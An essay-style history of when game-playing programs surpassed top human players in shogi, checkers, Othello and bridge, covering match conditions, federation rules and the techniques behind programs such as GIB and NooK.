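The third marker, a first win over a reigning champion, came in April 2017, when Ponanza won its first game against Amahiko Sato, the Meijin. That date probably depended more on who played than on when programs became good enough, because no holder of a major title open to both sexes had played an official game without a handicap against a program since Watanabe in 2007.

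The date when shogi programs lastingly surpassed the best humans is a matter of judgment. Around 2013 seems too early, though some Japanese writers choose it because of the first team match. Most of the professionals in that match were well below the top, and in 2014 Hoki and Kaneko still wrote that no evaluation function in shogi could outplay grandmasters. In October 2015 Takizawa wrote in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* that the best programs and the best humans were equally strong, and he held the same view in 2016.

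Ponanza's 2–0 win over Sato is weak evidence by itself, since a player would beat an equal opponent 2–0 one time in four. The whole series from 2013 is stronger evidence. Programs won 13 of the 18 games that had a winner, and equally matched sides would give them at least that many wins about one time in 20. But few of their opponents were among the very best players.

Games between programs allow an estimate of how AlphaZero would have done against Sato. By the spring of 2017, Elmo had finished ahead of a newer version of Ponanza than the one Sato played, and by December AlphaZero was about 400 Elo points above Elmo. If the Ponanza that played Sato was only his equal, and ratings gained against programs carry over to people, AlphaZero would have been expected to score around 90% against him. If only half of the lead carried over, it would still have been expected to score about 75%.

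The best estimate for when programs became lastingly superior is 2017. Lists of the years in which programs beat champions also give 2017, but they rely on Sato's defeat, and better evidence came afterward. The strongest programs may well have passed the top professionals a year or two earlier, but no match or measurement from those years shows it. The crossing took 43 years from Takizawa's first program in 1974, the same as in checkers from Strachey's program to Chinook's title.

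### Engines in 2025 and 2026

The programs have kept improving since. Takizawa judged in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2019)* that they had passed the top professionals, and by 2024 he considered them "clearly stronger". Professionals who watched that year's championship agreed.

The size of the programs' lead is unknown, because no top professional has played a program in an official match since 2017. Programmers test their engines against each other on a public server. In June 2026, one engine there, *Suisho11beta v922dev pet1204 16T+5a51531*, was rated 4319. A month later, a version that appears from its name to run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer costing less than a hundred dollars, was rated 3731. The gap implies that the engine on the larger machine would score about 97% against the Raspberry Pi version. Measuring the lead over Japan's best players would require professional ratings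 on the same scale.

Recent championship results suggest that engines have become strong enough to gain much more from moving first. Over the five championships up to 2024, the first player won about 58% of the games that had a winner. In the final league of May 2026, the first player scored 83.9%, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *AI programmes dashing hopes of second-move shogi players* (2026). Eight programs playing each other once make 28 games, so this is 23.5 points out of 28, with draws counting half. That is a small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce such a high score if the first player's win rate were still 58%. A newcomer called Hisui won, and some attendees worried that a program might eventually find a way for the first player to win every time. Proving that such a way exists is still a long way off because the game is so large.

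## Whether champions and federations would play computers

A program can only beat a champion who agrees to play it, so a federation's rule, a champion's refusal or the lack of a sponsor can delay the recorded date of a crossing by years. Shogi is the clearest case, as ten years passed between Akira Watanabe's game against a program in 2007 and the Meijin's in 2017.

### The Japan Shogi Association's rule of 2005

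On September 18, 2005, the professional Takanori Hashimoto played the program Tacos at a tournament in Komatsu. JAIST (2005), the institute that developed Tacos, described the game as the first in public between a computer and a professional without a handicap. In the lecture *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, Kazuki Kimura (2018), another professional, recalled that Tacos had the advantage in the opening and middle game before Hashimoto turned the game around. Two months before that game, Kimura had lost to the program Gekisashi while playing without his bishop, and had felt he would win the next time.

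Within a month the Japan Shogi Association, the professionals' governing body, told its members not to play computers in public without its permission. The Japan Times' *Shogi pros warned not to play computers* (2005) reported two motives. Kazuyoshi Nishimura, a director of the association, feared that a single loss could make people think professionals "are weaker than the software". Its president, Kunio Yonenaga, said that a match with a computer "has a market value of its own". According to Kimura, Yonenaga had long wanted any such match to be a big event with sponsors. A loss at a small local tournament would have used up much of that value with nothing in return.

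The association could still approve games, but it rarely did. Takizawa (2019), in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)*, counts only two important games without a handicap between programs and professionals from 2006 to 2010. These were Watanabe's win over Bonanza and Akara's win over the women's titleholder Ichiyo Shimizu. Takizawa also lists 35 games from those years against strong amateurs, whom the rule did not cover. Programs won 21 of them, including ten of the eleven played in 2010. Their progress in catching up with strong amateurs is therefore fairly well recorded, but there is almost no record of how they caught up with professionals. Takizawa thinks programs had probably reached the level of an average professional by 2010, and wishes they had played many more games against top players in those years.

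### The challenge of 2010

The Information Processing Society of Japan, the country's largest computing society, wanted to celebrate its 50th anniversary in 2010 by having a computer beat a top shogi professional. Hitoshi Matsubara, who led the computer side of the project, writes in *Professional Players Versus Computer Shogi* that he and two colleagues came up with the idea while drinking after a board meeting. They planned for the computer to play a leading woman in early 2009, a male professional that autumn and a top player in 2010, ideally Yoshiharu Habu, who then held the Meijin title.

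Money was the first obstacle. A large company that had seemed likely to sponsor the matches pulled out, and after the financial crisis of autumn 2008 the society couldn't find another sponsor. Matsubara pointed out that professionals play for a living and that a high-profile game is priced accordingly, though he gave no figure. In December 2009 the two sides agreed to hold a match the following autumn with or without a sponsor.

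On April 2, 2010, the society's officers put on academic gowns and handed Yonenaga a formal challenge. In a written reply, which TechWave (2010) printed, the association admired the challengers' nerve and insolence and named Shimizu as their first opponent. Hideyuki Nakashima, who chaired the project, wrote in *The Society Challenges the Japan Shogi Association* (2010), a set of articles in the society's magazine, that the association was still optimistic and wanted to wait about five more years before bringing out the Meijin. He had worried that if they didn't play soon, the programs would become too strong and the time for a match would pass.

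The seven-year delay between the challenge and the Meijin's match was partly deliberate. The Japan Shogi Association first put forward the women's titleholder, then its president, who had retired from play, and then teams of active professionals.

### The conditions of the Denou-sen

The series that led to the Meijin's match was called the Denou-sen. It began in January 2012, when Yonenaga, who had introduced the 2005 rule, played the program Bonkras himself. Dwango, the company behind the video site Niconico, organized and broadcast the series, which gave Yonenaga the big event he had wanted.

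The professionals in the team matches of 2013 to 2015 volunteered or were recommended. Kimura did not want to be chosen. He had seen Yonenaga spend as much time as an active player looking for weaknesses in Bonkras, and thought such preparation would be a burden on top of his regular games. The most successful professionals have the most games to prepare for, so they had good reason to stay away. From 2016 the professionals held a tournament, and the winner played two games against the program, so a program could beat a titleholder only if one entered and won the tournament.

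The main conditions were these:

- **Time.** In 2017 each side had five hours, followed by one minute per move. According to Kimura, the organizers considered three hours a little short and thought six would tire the human player.
- **Hardware.** From 2014 the organizers limited each program to a single processor.
- **Practice.** Professionals could play against their opponent's program before the match.
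- **Freezing.** The programmers could not change the program once the professional had started practicing against it.

Shimizu had also practiced against the four programs that made up Akara. Matsubara wanted to avoid the complaints that followed Garry Kasparov's chess match against Deep Blue, for which IBM had all of Kasparov's games but gave him no information about its program. Shimizu's practice helped less than it might have, because Akara ran on much faster computers in the match. Once the organizers limited the hardware, a practice copy could be as strong as the program in the match.

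The last three conditions all helped the professionals. In 2015, for example, they won twice by exploiting faults in the programs. A program's win under these conditions is therefore stronger evidence than a win with unlimited hardware and no practice for the human. A loss is weaker evidence, because the programmer might already have had a better version than the one that played.

The series ended in 2017, after Ponanza beat the Meijin, Amahiko Sato, in both games. Kimura did not expect anyone to challenge a program again. Because Ponanza had won all seven of its games since 2013, he concluded that it might well have passed the professionals early on, though he hadn't wanted to admit it at the time. A program only as strong as its opponents would win all seven games once in 128 tries. But by the end of 2015 Ponanza had played and won just three, which such a program would do one time in eight.

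Kimura heard Hiroyuki Iida, the former professional whose group wrote Tacos, say in a 2014 lecture that a program could beat the professionals of the day even if it played without a rook. Kimura's own view was that programs and professionals were about equal, and he thought the truth lay somewhere between that and Iida's claim. The results don't support an advantage anywhere near a rook, since the professionals won three of the five games in 2015.

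### A goal declared met without a match

The computing society ended its shogi project without waiting for a program to play the Meijin. In *Declaration of the End of the Computer Shogi Project*, Matsubara (2015) announced that the project had in effect achieved its goal, although no top professional had played a program since it began. He based this on an analysis showing that programs had caught up with the top professionals by February 2015. By "caught up" he meant that programs would probably win more games than they lost over a large number of games, but could still lose any one of them.

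He gave little evidence for the declaration. The only analysis he cited had appeared in August 2014, so the date of February 2015 must have been a projection or have come from something he didn't cite. He had also predicted, soon after Akara's win, that programs would reach this level by 2015 at the latest. Still, the declaration was probably about right, and Takizawa reached a similar judgment that autumn.

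Matsubara defined a top professional as someone who had held several titles, such as Meijin and Ryuo, for several years or more. Sato won his first Meijin title in 2016 and held no other major title when he played Ponanza, so he would not have qualified. By the society's standard, no top professional has lost an official game to a program.

In October 2016 the association announced that it would ban smartphones and other electronic devices during official games from December, to stop players from getting help from shogi software, according to an Asahi Shimbun report reposted in the online discussion *Top shogi player cheating*. Players could still use programs to prepare, and by 2026 nearly all professionals did.

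### Checkers: a willing champion and reluctant federations

In checkers, the champion wanted to play a computer, but the federations objected. Chinook qualified in 1990 to challenge Marion Tinsley for the world title. Schaeffer writes in *Man Versus Machine* that the American Checker Federation and the English Draughts Association argued at length over whether machines should compete for human titles. Schaeffer and Tinsley agreed to play before either federation had decided, and signed a contract in October 1991. When the federations refused to sanction the match, Tinsley gave up his title and played for a new man-machine title.

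The federations objected to a computer holding the title, not to people playing computers. Propp's *Chinook* (1997), an account of the 1994 rematch, reports that the American federation had long offered $5,000 for the first program to beat the world champion. Propp also notes that until about 1934, checkers champions could keep their titles for long periods by finding excuses not to play. But Tinsley replied "Good!" when Schaeffer told him that a faster computer would make Chinook stronger.

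The two-year wait between Chinook's qualification and the match probably hid very little about the program's strength. Schaeffer says that the team's work after 1990 had not made Chinook play better, and that after it played a match against Asa Long, another leading player, the team thought Tinsley would beat it easily. A version with a new evaluation function then scored only 53.5% against the old one. In the U.S. Open the week before London, Chinook lost its first two matches because of a program error, which the team found just in time. An earlier match would most likely have gone worse for Chinook.

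### Othello: the insult in *Byte*

Early Othello programs had few chances to play strong human players. In 1981, *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* noted that programs did not take part in human tournaments.

In May 1993 Hans Berliner, who had written the backgammon program BKG, published an article called "Losing the Human Edge" in the computer magazine *Byte*. He wrote that human Othello players, "sensing the potential for defeat, are refusing all computer challenges". A French player sent the article to Takeshi Murakami in Japan. Murakami says he felt "pure anger", because as far as he knew, Berliner had never invited any of Japan's top players. He wrote to Berliner that he would accept a challenge from any player, "living or otherwise".

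Berliner tried to arrange a match, but his wife was ill and he couldn't find sponsors. In 1995 Michael Buro asked Murakami if he was still interested in playing a top Othello program, and they agreed to hold a match as soon as possible. Murakami won the world championship in November 1996, and Buro called him a few days later. Buro's employer, NEC, would pay for Murakami and his wife to travel to Princeton in August 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, and all six of Japan's main television networks sent crews to the Othello match.

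Berliner was wrong about Murakami but partly right about some other players. Several in Japan urged Murakami not to play, fearing that a loss would make people think Othello was as simple as it looks. Murakami shared this worry but thought that refusing out of fear would damage a champion's authority more than losing. The four years between his letter and the match were due much more to money and illness than to any refusal.

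### How late the recorded dates may be

A rough calculation suggests that if a leading shogi titleholder had played ten serious games a year against the best program, the first loss would probably have come by 2013, four years before Sato's. Takizawa reports Iida's estimates that a program needed a rating of 2750 on an Internet shogi server's scale to win the computer championship in 2008, and 2850 in 2009. If progress continued at about 100 points a year and programs drew level with the top professionals in 2015, they were about 200 points behind in 2013. A player 200 points behind wins about 24% of games, so a program's chance of winning at least one game in ten would have been 1 − 0.76^10, or 94%.

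For Othello, the best evidence is how much Logistello improved. Together, ProbCut and the new evaluation of 1997 added roughly 300 to 350 points. If Logistello led Murakami by more than that in 1997, as Jay Scott's guess of about 800 points implies, it might have been his equal soon after its debut in 1993. But this calculation leaves out the gains from faster computers and from openings Logistello learned by playing itself, so a delay of two or three years seems more likely than four.

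| Game | Marker | Recorded date | Likely delay | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | First win over a champion | 1992 | One year at most | Tinsley had played Chinook since 1990, and it had barely improved |
| Othello | Lasting superiority | 1997 | Two or three years | Gains between versions, and a guess at the final lead |
| Shogi | First win over a champion | 2017 | About four years | Estimated rate of progress, and expert opinion that programs drew level in 2015 |
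| Shogi | Lasting superiority | 2017 | Up to two years | The same |
| Backgammon | Lasting superiority | 2002 | Up to four years | TD-Gammon's smaller errors in moving its pieces in the 1998 match |
| Scrabble | First win over a champion | 1998 | Up to 11 years | Maven's eight wins in ten games at a strong tournament in December 1986 |

These are estimates of when a program would have reached the marker if the best players had played it regularly. The Scrabble figure is the least certain, because it comes from ten games in which luck mattered a lot. With that much luck involved, even a somewhat weaker program would soon have won a game against a champion. Bridge has no recorded crossing, so it has no delay to estimate.

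Easy access to champions can also make the crossing date too early. If Luigi Villa had refused to play BKG in 1979, the first win by a program over a reigning backgammon champion would probably have come in the 1990s, when programs were close to champion strength.

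## Bridge: playing the cards with hands hidden

People had been writing bridge programs since the early 1960s, but in the early 1990s the programs were still so weak that no champion had a reason to avoid playing them. In 1994 Bob Hamman, who had won the world team championship seven times, said, "They would have to improve to be hopeless." Ginsberg (2011) quotes him in *GIB*, which first appeared in 2001, and rates the strongest programs before his own slightly below the average club player.

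Zia Mahmood, another leading player, offered £1,000,000 in 1990 to anyone whose program could beat him, which looked like a safe bet at the time. The offer may date from 1989, because David Levy, co-author of the Othello program The Moor, published the paper "The Million Pound Bridge Program" that year.

Bridge teams play the same deals at two tables and compare the results. They convert the difference on each deal into international match points (IMPs), a scale that compresses large differences so that one unusual deal doesn't decide a match. According to Ginsberg, an expert is about 1.5 IMPs per deal better than an average club player, and the best players in the world are about 0.5 better still. Luck has a much larger effect on any one deal, where the result between equal teams has a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs.

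Bidding and card play need different methods, and programs became good at card play much sooner. Card play consists of 13 tricks. In each trick, every player plays one card, following the suit of the first card if they can. The highest card of that suit wins, unless someone plays a trump. Declarer sees 26 of the 52 cards and has to guess how the other 26 are split between the two defenders.

### Bridge Baron's plans

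Programs could not search every possible order of play, because an average deal has about 2.3 × 10^24 of them, according to *Success in Spades* (Smith, Nau and Throop, 1998). Most programs therefore matched the cards against patterns written by a programmer and looked ahead very little. Tom Throop's commercial program Bridge Baron had won four computer championships this way, but it was becoming hard to improve.

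Human players think in terms of standard ploys, so Smith and colleagues had the program plan by searching through ploys instead of single cards. One ploy is the finesse. Suppose dummy, the hand lying face up on the table, has the ace and queen of hearts, and an opponent has the king. Declarer leads a low heart toward dummy. If West, who plays next, plays low, declarer plays dummy's queen, which wins if West has the king and loses if East does.

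In their example, making the contract scores 620 points and the failed finesse costs 200. If each defender is equally likely to have the king, the finesse is worth

0.5 × 620 − 0.5 × 200 = +210

The other plan, taking the certain winners at once, scores −100, so the program finesses. With so few choices at each turn, an average deal has only about 26,000 lines of play, and the program can search them all.

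On 1,000 random deals, the new version did better than the old one as declarer on 250, worse on 191 and equally well on the rest. Equal programs would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. In July 1997 the new version won the computer championship in Albuquerque. But Ginsberg estimates that planning gained it only about a third of an IMP per deal, which left it well short of a good amateur. It could use only the ploys its programmers had included, and they had left out some of the more advanced ones because those seldom come up.

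### How GIB chose a card

Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB came last of the five entrants in Albuquerque but won the championship in Chicago a year later. It relied on double-dummy analysis, which treats all four hands as visible, rather than imitating human ploys. With nothing hidden, bridge becomes a game like checkers, and alpha-beta search can find the best card.

To choose a card in a real game, GIB did the following:

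1. Deal the unseen cards at random, usually 50 times, keeping only deals that fit the bidding and the cards played so far.
2. For each of these deals and each card it could legally play, work out the double-dummy result.
3. Average the results for each card and play the one with the best average.

David Levy suggested this in his 1989 paper, but GIB was the first serious program to do it. The method resembles Maven's simulations in Scrabble, except that GIB solved each sampled deal exactly instead of playing on for a few moves.

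That required a very fast solver. GIB stored each result for a whole group of positions instead of a single one. If the search proved that only the ace, king and queen of spades could win a trick by rank, GIB replaced the lower spades with x's. The stored result then covered every position that differed only in those small cards. GIB could solve a full deal in about a second, examining 18,000 positions on average.

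GIB also used the other players' actions to infer which cards they held. Suppose West had a chance to play the king of spades and didn't, and that holding it back would be a mistake in 80% of the deals where West has it. GIB took this as odds of four to one that West did not have the king, and gave less weight to sampled deals where West did.

Ginsberg tested GIB on Bridge Master, a commercial set of 180 declarer problems at five levels of difficulty. GIB solved 100, taking 90 seconds per deal. An older version of Bridge Baron, which lacked the planning, solved fewer than one in five. In one game against Bridge Baron, GIB found a type of ending that Ginsberg says nobody had described in the bridge literature.

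### The flaw in averaging

GIB's failures on Bridge Master were mostly of one kind. It often missed a line of play that combined two chances. Ginsberg explains why with an example in which the contract depends on who has the queen of spades. Declarer has four possible lines:

| Line | Queen with West | Queen with East | GIB's estimate | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: play West for the queen | Wins | Loses | 50% | 50% |
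| B: play East for the queen | Loses | Wins | 50% | 50% |
| C: wait, then guess | Wins | Wins | 100% | 50% |
| D: a line that works either way | Wins | Wins | 100% | 100% |

GIB misjudges line C because every deal it samples shows where the queen is. In each deal, it waits and then plays West or East for the queen, whichever holds it. Waiting therefore appears to win every time, although a real declarer will know no more on the next trick than on this one. GIB rates C as highly as D, so it picks one of them at random and makes the contract 75% of the time instead of 100%.

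Researchers call this error strategy fusion, because it fuses the right play for each layout into a single strategy that nobody could follow without seeing the cards. The same error makes a program put off decisions. It also gives the program no reason to play a card just to find out where the others are, because its calculations assume it will find out anyway.

### The tests of 1998

GIB played Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg at an artificial intelligence conference in the summer of 1998. The match included bidding and lasted 14 deals over two hours. The two champions won by 6.31 IMPs, and the result was in doubt until the last deal.

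This is weak evidence of GIB's strength. Over 14 deals the standard deviation is about 5.5 × √14, or 21 IMPs. On Ginsberg's scale, an average club player should lose to the best players in the world by about 28 IMPs over that many deals, but would do as well as GIB about one time in seven. Ginsberg himself thought GIB had been the luckier side.

The Par Contest in Lille that August was a much better test of card play. Each competitor sat alone at a computer and played declarer on 12 very hard deals by the Swiss expert Pietro Bernasconi. Robson (1998), who competed, wrote in *Last chance* that Bernasconi had taken years to devise the deals. The computer played the defenders' cards, and a lucky guess earned nothing. According to the championship bulletin, *Rosenberg Wins Par Contest* (1998), players started each deal with 2,000 points and lost some for every error and every minute they took.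 A third error reduced the score for that deal to zero.

Rosenberg won with 16,850 points out of 24,000. GIB led at the halfway point but came twelfth of 35, with 11,210. (Robson counts 35 human players, but the bulletin names 34.) Hamman, who had thought programs worse than hopeless four years earlier, came sixth with 14,640. Mahmood finished behind GIB, since he was not among the top 18 humans, the last of whom scored 9,360.

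GIB benefited slightly from the scoring because it took only about ten minutes per deal, while the humans could take up to 90. Twelve deals is also a small sample. But the field included many of the world's best card players, so finishing in the top third is good evidence that GIB was an expert declarer. Mahmood was impressed by how fast GIB had improved and withdrew his prize.

GIB lost roughly 13,000 points, about 1,000 of them because of time and about 6,000 because it didn't understand what the bidding implied about the hidden hands. It lost the other 6,000 by missing the right line of play on deals where that line combined several chances, which is the mistake shown in the table above.

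### Ginsberg's repair

The bulletin called GIB's technique as declarer "already top class", but Ginsberg rebuilt it to remove strategy fusion. *Inner-Learning* (2026) credits Ian Frank and David Basin with pioneering search under incomplete information. They had proposed searching through complete plans for a deal instead of single cards, but their method was too slow for anything but small endings. Ginsberg found an exact method that could solve endings with 32 cards left in about a minute, but each additional card multiplied the time by about 100, and a deal starts with 52.

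He therefore settled for an approximation. A group of layouts is achievable if declarer has one plan that makes the contract in all of them without looking at the hidden cards. GIB searches for the most probable group:

1. Put the sampled deals in some order and start with an empty group.
2. Take the next deal. If a single plan wins in that deal and in every deal already in the group, add it. Otherwise leave it out.
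3. At the end of the list, move the deals left out closer to the front and build a new group.
4. After several rounds, follow the plan for the group with the highest total probability.

Suppose GIB samples six deals, and East has the queen of spades in five of them. Line D wins in all six, so the group grows to include them all and GIB plays D. Line C no longer looks as good, because declarer must make the same guess in all deals that declarer can't tell apart.

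Now suppose line D doesn't exist. If the deal where West has the queen comes first in the list, GIB adds it and then has to leave out the other five, because no plan wins in both cases. In the next round those five move forward in the list and form their own group, which covers five of the six deals instead of one, so GIB plays East for the queen.

The change made a large difference on set problems:

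| Source | Problems | Solved by averaging | Solved after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Master | 180 | 100 | 163 |
| Par Contest, 1998 | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Par Contest, 1990 | 18 | 8 | 14 |

Ginsberg counted a line as correct unless it was clearly worse than another, a lenient standard for everyone. Even so, he found that Bridge Master's own answers were the best available in only 171 of the 180 deals, so GIB was close to the level of the person who set the problems.

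In full matches between the two versions, the repaired one won by only about 0.1 IMPs per deal. Problem setters look for deals where the right line combines chances, and such deals are probably much rarer at the table. Differences in bidding and defense also affected those matches, so the figure is rough.

The repair assumes that the defenders know where every card is. This is somewhat realistic, because defenders signal to each other with the cards they play, and in championship records they made fewer mistakes than declarers from the fourth trick on. But the assumption limits the method to declarer's play, so GIB kept using simple averaging when it defended. Ginsberg tried having it work out what each of the other players could see, so that it could make things easier for its partner and harder for declarer. This took so much computing that GIB could sample far fewer deals, and it played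 slightly worse.

Tristan Cazenave and Véronique Ventos later addressed strategy fusion with an algorithm called αμ. It looks ahead through several of declarer's plays, records which sampled deals each line would win, and only then uses double-dummy results. Ventos co-founded NukkAI, a French company that went on to work on declarer play.

### Jack and WBridge5

According to Ginsberg, all the other competitive programs had switched to sampling and double-dummy analysis by 2001. But Smith and colleagues say that every later commercial release of Bridge Baron also used their older planning algorithm.

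Two of the strongest programs of the following years were Jack, by a Dutch team that included Hans Kuijf, and WBridge5, by Yves Costel of France. An earlier version of Costel's program lost the 2000 championship final to GIB by 101 IMPs over 58 deals. At the eighth computer championship a few years later, Bridge Baron, WBridge5 and Jack finished the first stage with 147, 145 and 138 points, so no program was far ahead.

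In 2005 the Dutch magazine *IMP* published matches between Jack and seven leading Dutch pairs. Jack beat three of the pairs but lost overall by 385 IMPs to 359 over 196 deals. Luck could easily account for that deficit of 0.13 IMPs per deal. The matches also included bidding and defense, so the result doesn't separately measure how well Jack played the cards as declarer. WBridge5 has served mainly as a standard opponent for other programs, which is little help in comparing it with experts.

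### The NukkAI challenge

In March 2022 NukkAI held a two-day contest in Paris between its program NooK and eight world champions. The contest isolated declarer play even more strictly than the Par Contest had, and over far more deals. Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* describes the format as 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, with a champion playing declarer against two robot defenders on each deal.

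NooK played the same deals against the same robots, so neither side had better cards. There was no bidding. *Bridge to Explainable AI*, an account in an AI newsletter, says the organizers fixed the contract and trumps for each deal in advance. Each champion presumably played 100 of the 800 deals, since nobody could play them all in two days.

NooK had the better score in 67 of the 80 sets. According to Pocket, the final totals were 6,147 for the program and 5,238 for the humans, so the program scored 17% higher. Two equal players would produce a result as lopsided as 67 to 13 by luck less than once in a million contests.

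#### What was inside NooK

NukkAI did not reveal exactly how NooK worked, and no full technical account of it seems to have appeared since. Vanian (2022), in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, describes it as neurosymbolic, which means that it combined neural networks with explicit rules. The company's earlier papers suggest three ingredients:

- **Rules.** These are if-then statements with probabilities attached. One might say that a defender who leads a low heart has at least four hearts in 80% of cases. (This example is invented.) A program can combine many such rules to estimate where the hidden cards are.
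- **Learning.** A method called probabilistic inductive logic programming finds rules like these, and their probabilities, from examples. Neural networks can pick up patterns that are hard to write as rules.
- **Search.** A variant of Monte Carlo search samples possible layouts and compares the cards declarer could play.

GIB had also combined rules, sampling and search, but a person wrote its bidding rules, and it made no real use of learning. It lost about 6,000 points in Lille because it could not interpret the bidding, a weakness that better estimates of the hidden hands would address. In Paris there was no bidding to interpret, so any advantage from better estimates must have come from the cards the defenders played.

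NooK was considered important for its method as well as its score. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College, whose group developed this kind of logic programming over twenty years, called the result a "fundamental breakthrough" for white-box AI, by which he meant systems that learn in a more human way and whose decisions people can follow, unlike those of a large neural network. The result is evidence that a partly rule-based program can be very strong, but the contest scored only NooK's play and not its explanations, so it provides hardly any evidence that people can understand the program.

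#### Brown's objections

Noam Brown, a researcher at Meta known for his poker programs, objected to headlines saying that AI had beaten human champions at bridge. According to Vanian, Brown pointed out that NooK didn't bid, which he called the hardest part of the game, and that it didn't play with humans, who adapt and are much harder opponents than a fixed program. He concluded that "Bridge remains an unsolved challenge for A.I."

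He was right about the headlines. But the point about bidding doesn't weaken the narrower claim that NooK played declarer better than the champions, because neither side had to bid. The point about the robots is more serious, because a program that has practiced against particular robots can learn their habits, just as some shogi professionals found repeatable faults in programs. NukkAI hasn't published how it trained NooK, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lead came from this. Human declarers also win tricks by giving defenders a chance to make mistakes, and a play that fools a person may not fool a robot.

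NooK won by so much that it was probably at least as good a declarer as the champions against any opponents, but the contest doesn't prove it. The contest also left out defense, which is half of the card play for most players and was one of GIB's weakest areas. For declarer play alone, reasonable dates are the early 1960s for the first work, 1998 for expert level and 2022 for the first convincing win over champions. Showing lasting superiority would require a match against human defenders, or at least against robots that neither side had seen before.

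Recent work has done little to settle this. *Inner-Learning*, from October 2026, takes an existing program for trick-taking games and rewrites its knowledge of how to update beliefs about the hidden cards as explicit rules. That aim is close to Muggleton's, and the paper does not try to make the program stronger. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* tested new search programs against WBridge5 in September 2026. In the first of five series of runs, the new programs won 4% to 12% of the time, and sixteen times as much search brought no steady improvement. Those games apparently included the bidding, so the losses may have come more from the auction than from the play of the cards.

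## Bridge: bidding with a partner

As of late 2026, there is no record of a program reliably beating top pairs at full bridge, which includes both bidding and card play. Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, knew of no program that consistently outperformed the best humans. The first reply to *Has AI solved Bridge* (2026), a question posted on a players' forum that April, was "not yet".

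The closest thing to a proper test seems to be a 2005 series in which Jack beat three of seven leading Dutch pairs and lost narrowly overall. Programs do beat ordinary players, however. One forum contributor recalled that GIB averages a percentage score in the high 50s against English club and tournament players, where 50% is average. Another program, Argine, ranked third in the world by average score on the app FunBridge. But the ranking is the app's own, and the person who cited it suspected that champions don't concentrate fully when they play on their phones.

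### A code that everyone can hear

A bid names a number from one to seven and either a trump suit or no trumps. The pair must win six more tricks than that number, out of 13. The 35 possible bids rank first by number and then, from lowest to highest, by clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades and no trumps. Each bid must rank above the one before. A player can also pass, double an opponent's bid to raise the stakes, or redouble. Three passes in a row end the auction, and the last bid becomes the contract.

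A pair that bids four hearts and wins ten tricks gets a "game" bonus of 300 or 500 points. It wouldn't get that bonus if it had bid only three hearts and won the same ten tricks, and it loses points if it bids four and wins only nine. Partners therefore use lower bids with agreed meanings to describe their hands before they commit to a final bid.

Players measure a hand in high-card points: four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack, which makes 40 in the deck. A pair usually needs about 25 for game. Here is an invented auction with fairly standard meanings:

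| Player | Bid | What it shows | Higher bids left |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1♥ | At least 12 points and five hearts | 32 |
| East | 1♠ | A fair hand with long spades | 31 |
| South | 2♠ | A good hand with support for hearts | 26 |
| West | 3♠ | Support for spades, perhaps with a weak hand | 21 |
| North | 4♥ | Willingness to try for ten tricks | 17 |

East has already shown spades, so South can use 2♠ as an artificial bid, one that doesn't propose spades as trumps. West's 3♠ prevents North from bidding 3♥, which would have shown a minimum hand. North now has to choose between passing and bidding game with less information than either partner would like. But West's bid also helps North guess where the spades are. East and West, in turn, have heard everything that North and South told each other.

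Partners agree on what their bids mean. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) gives the example of an opening bid of 2♥, which used to show a very strong hand with hearts. It now usually shows a weak hand with long hearts, because players get far more chances to obstruct their opponents than to describe a huge hand.

Some partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes on their agreements, according to *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020). Partners can't keep these agreements secret because the rules entitle opponents to know what every bid means, either from documents exchanged in advance or from explanations during the auction. A pair can still gain by having a more efficient code, though tournaments restrict which agreements they may use.

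### Rule databases and simulated auctions

GIB's knowledge of bidding consisted of about 7,400 rules. There are 635 billion possible hands and about 10^47 possible auctions, so any set of rules leaves gaps. Some rules also conflict. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) quotes one rule that a player with at least four diamonds and four clubs should open 1♦ and bid 2♣ next, and another that a player must not bid a five-card club or diamond suit twice and should open the longer of the two. A player with five of each can't tell which rule to follow.

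GIB checked what the rules suggested with the same kind of sampling it used in card play:

1. Sample deals that fit the auction so far.
2. For each candidate bid and each deal, use the rules to project the rest of the auction. If no rule applies, assume that the player passes.
3. Work out the double-dummy result of the final contract.
4. Make the bid with the best total.

This works only if the rules are a good model of what the other three players will do. Ginsberg gave the example of a gap in the database around the rare bid of 7♦. If the rules had the opponents reply with a hopeless 7♥, which fails by five tricks and gives GIB's side 250 points, 7♦ would look excellent in the simulations. Real opponents would double 7♦ and might collect 1,100 points. A program that only followed its rules would hardly ever run into this fault, but GIB's search picks whichever bid scores best, so it tends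 to choose bids that lead to the situations the database handles worst.

Cautious rules caused a milder problem. Each partner assumed the other was bidding cautiously and bid a little more to compensate, so together they bid too high. Ginsberg added several safeguards against such errors.

### Learning from recorded auctions

Chih-Kuan Yeh and Hsuan-Tien Lin replaced the rules with a neural network in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Reinforcement learning means adjusting a program toward choices that led to good scores. Their network outscored WBridge5, but only in a simplified auction with at most five bids and opponents who always passed. More than 83% of expert auctions are longer than that. Tian and colleagues later adapted the network to auctions in which both sides bid, and their own program beat it by almost three IMPs per board. (A board is a deal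 that both teams play.)

Rong and colleagues built the first neural network system for full auctions. They started by training two networks on about a million games from expert tournaments. One estimated the probability that the player's partner held each card, and the other used those estimates to choose a bid.

They ignored the opponents' cards because an experiment showed that the split between the opponents affected the number of tricks less than the partner's cards did. They fixed one player's hand, redealt the others many times and worked out how many tricks the declarer would win in each contract. The standard deviation of the number of tricks was usually more than 1.5 when the partner's cards changed, and usually less than one when only the split between the two opponents changed.

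The program then bid 2 million random deals against earlier versions of itself, adjusting its weights θ by this rule:

θ(new) = θ + α × r × (1/M) × Σ ∇ log σ(b | s)

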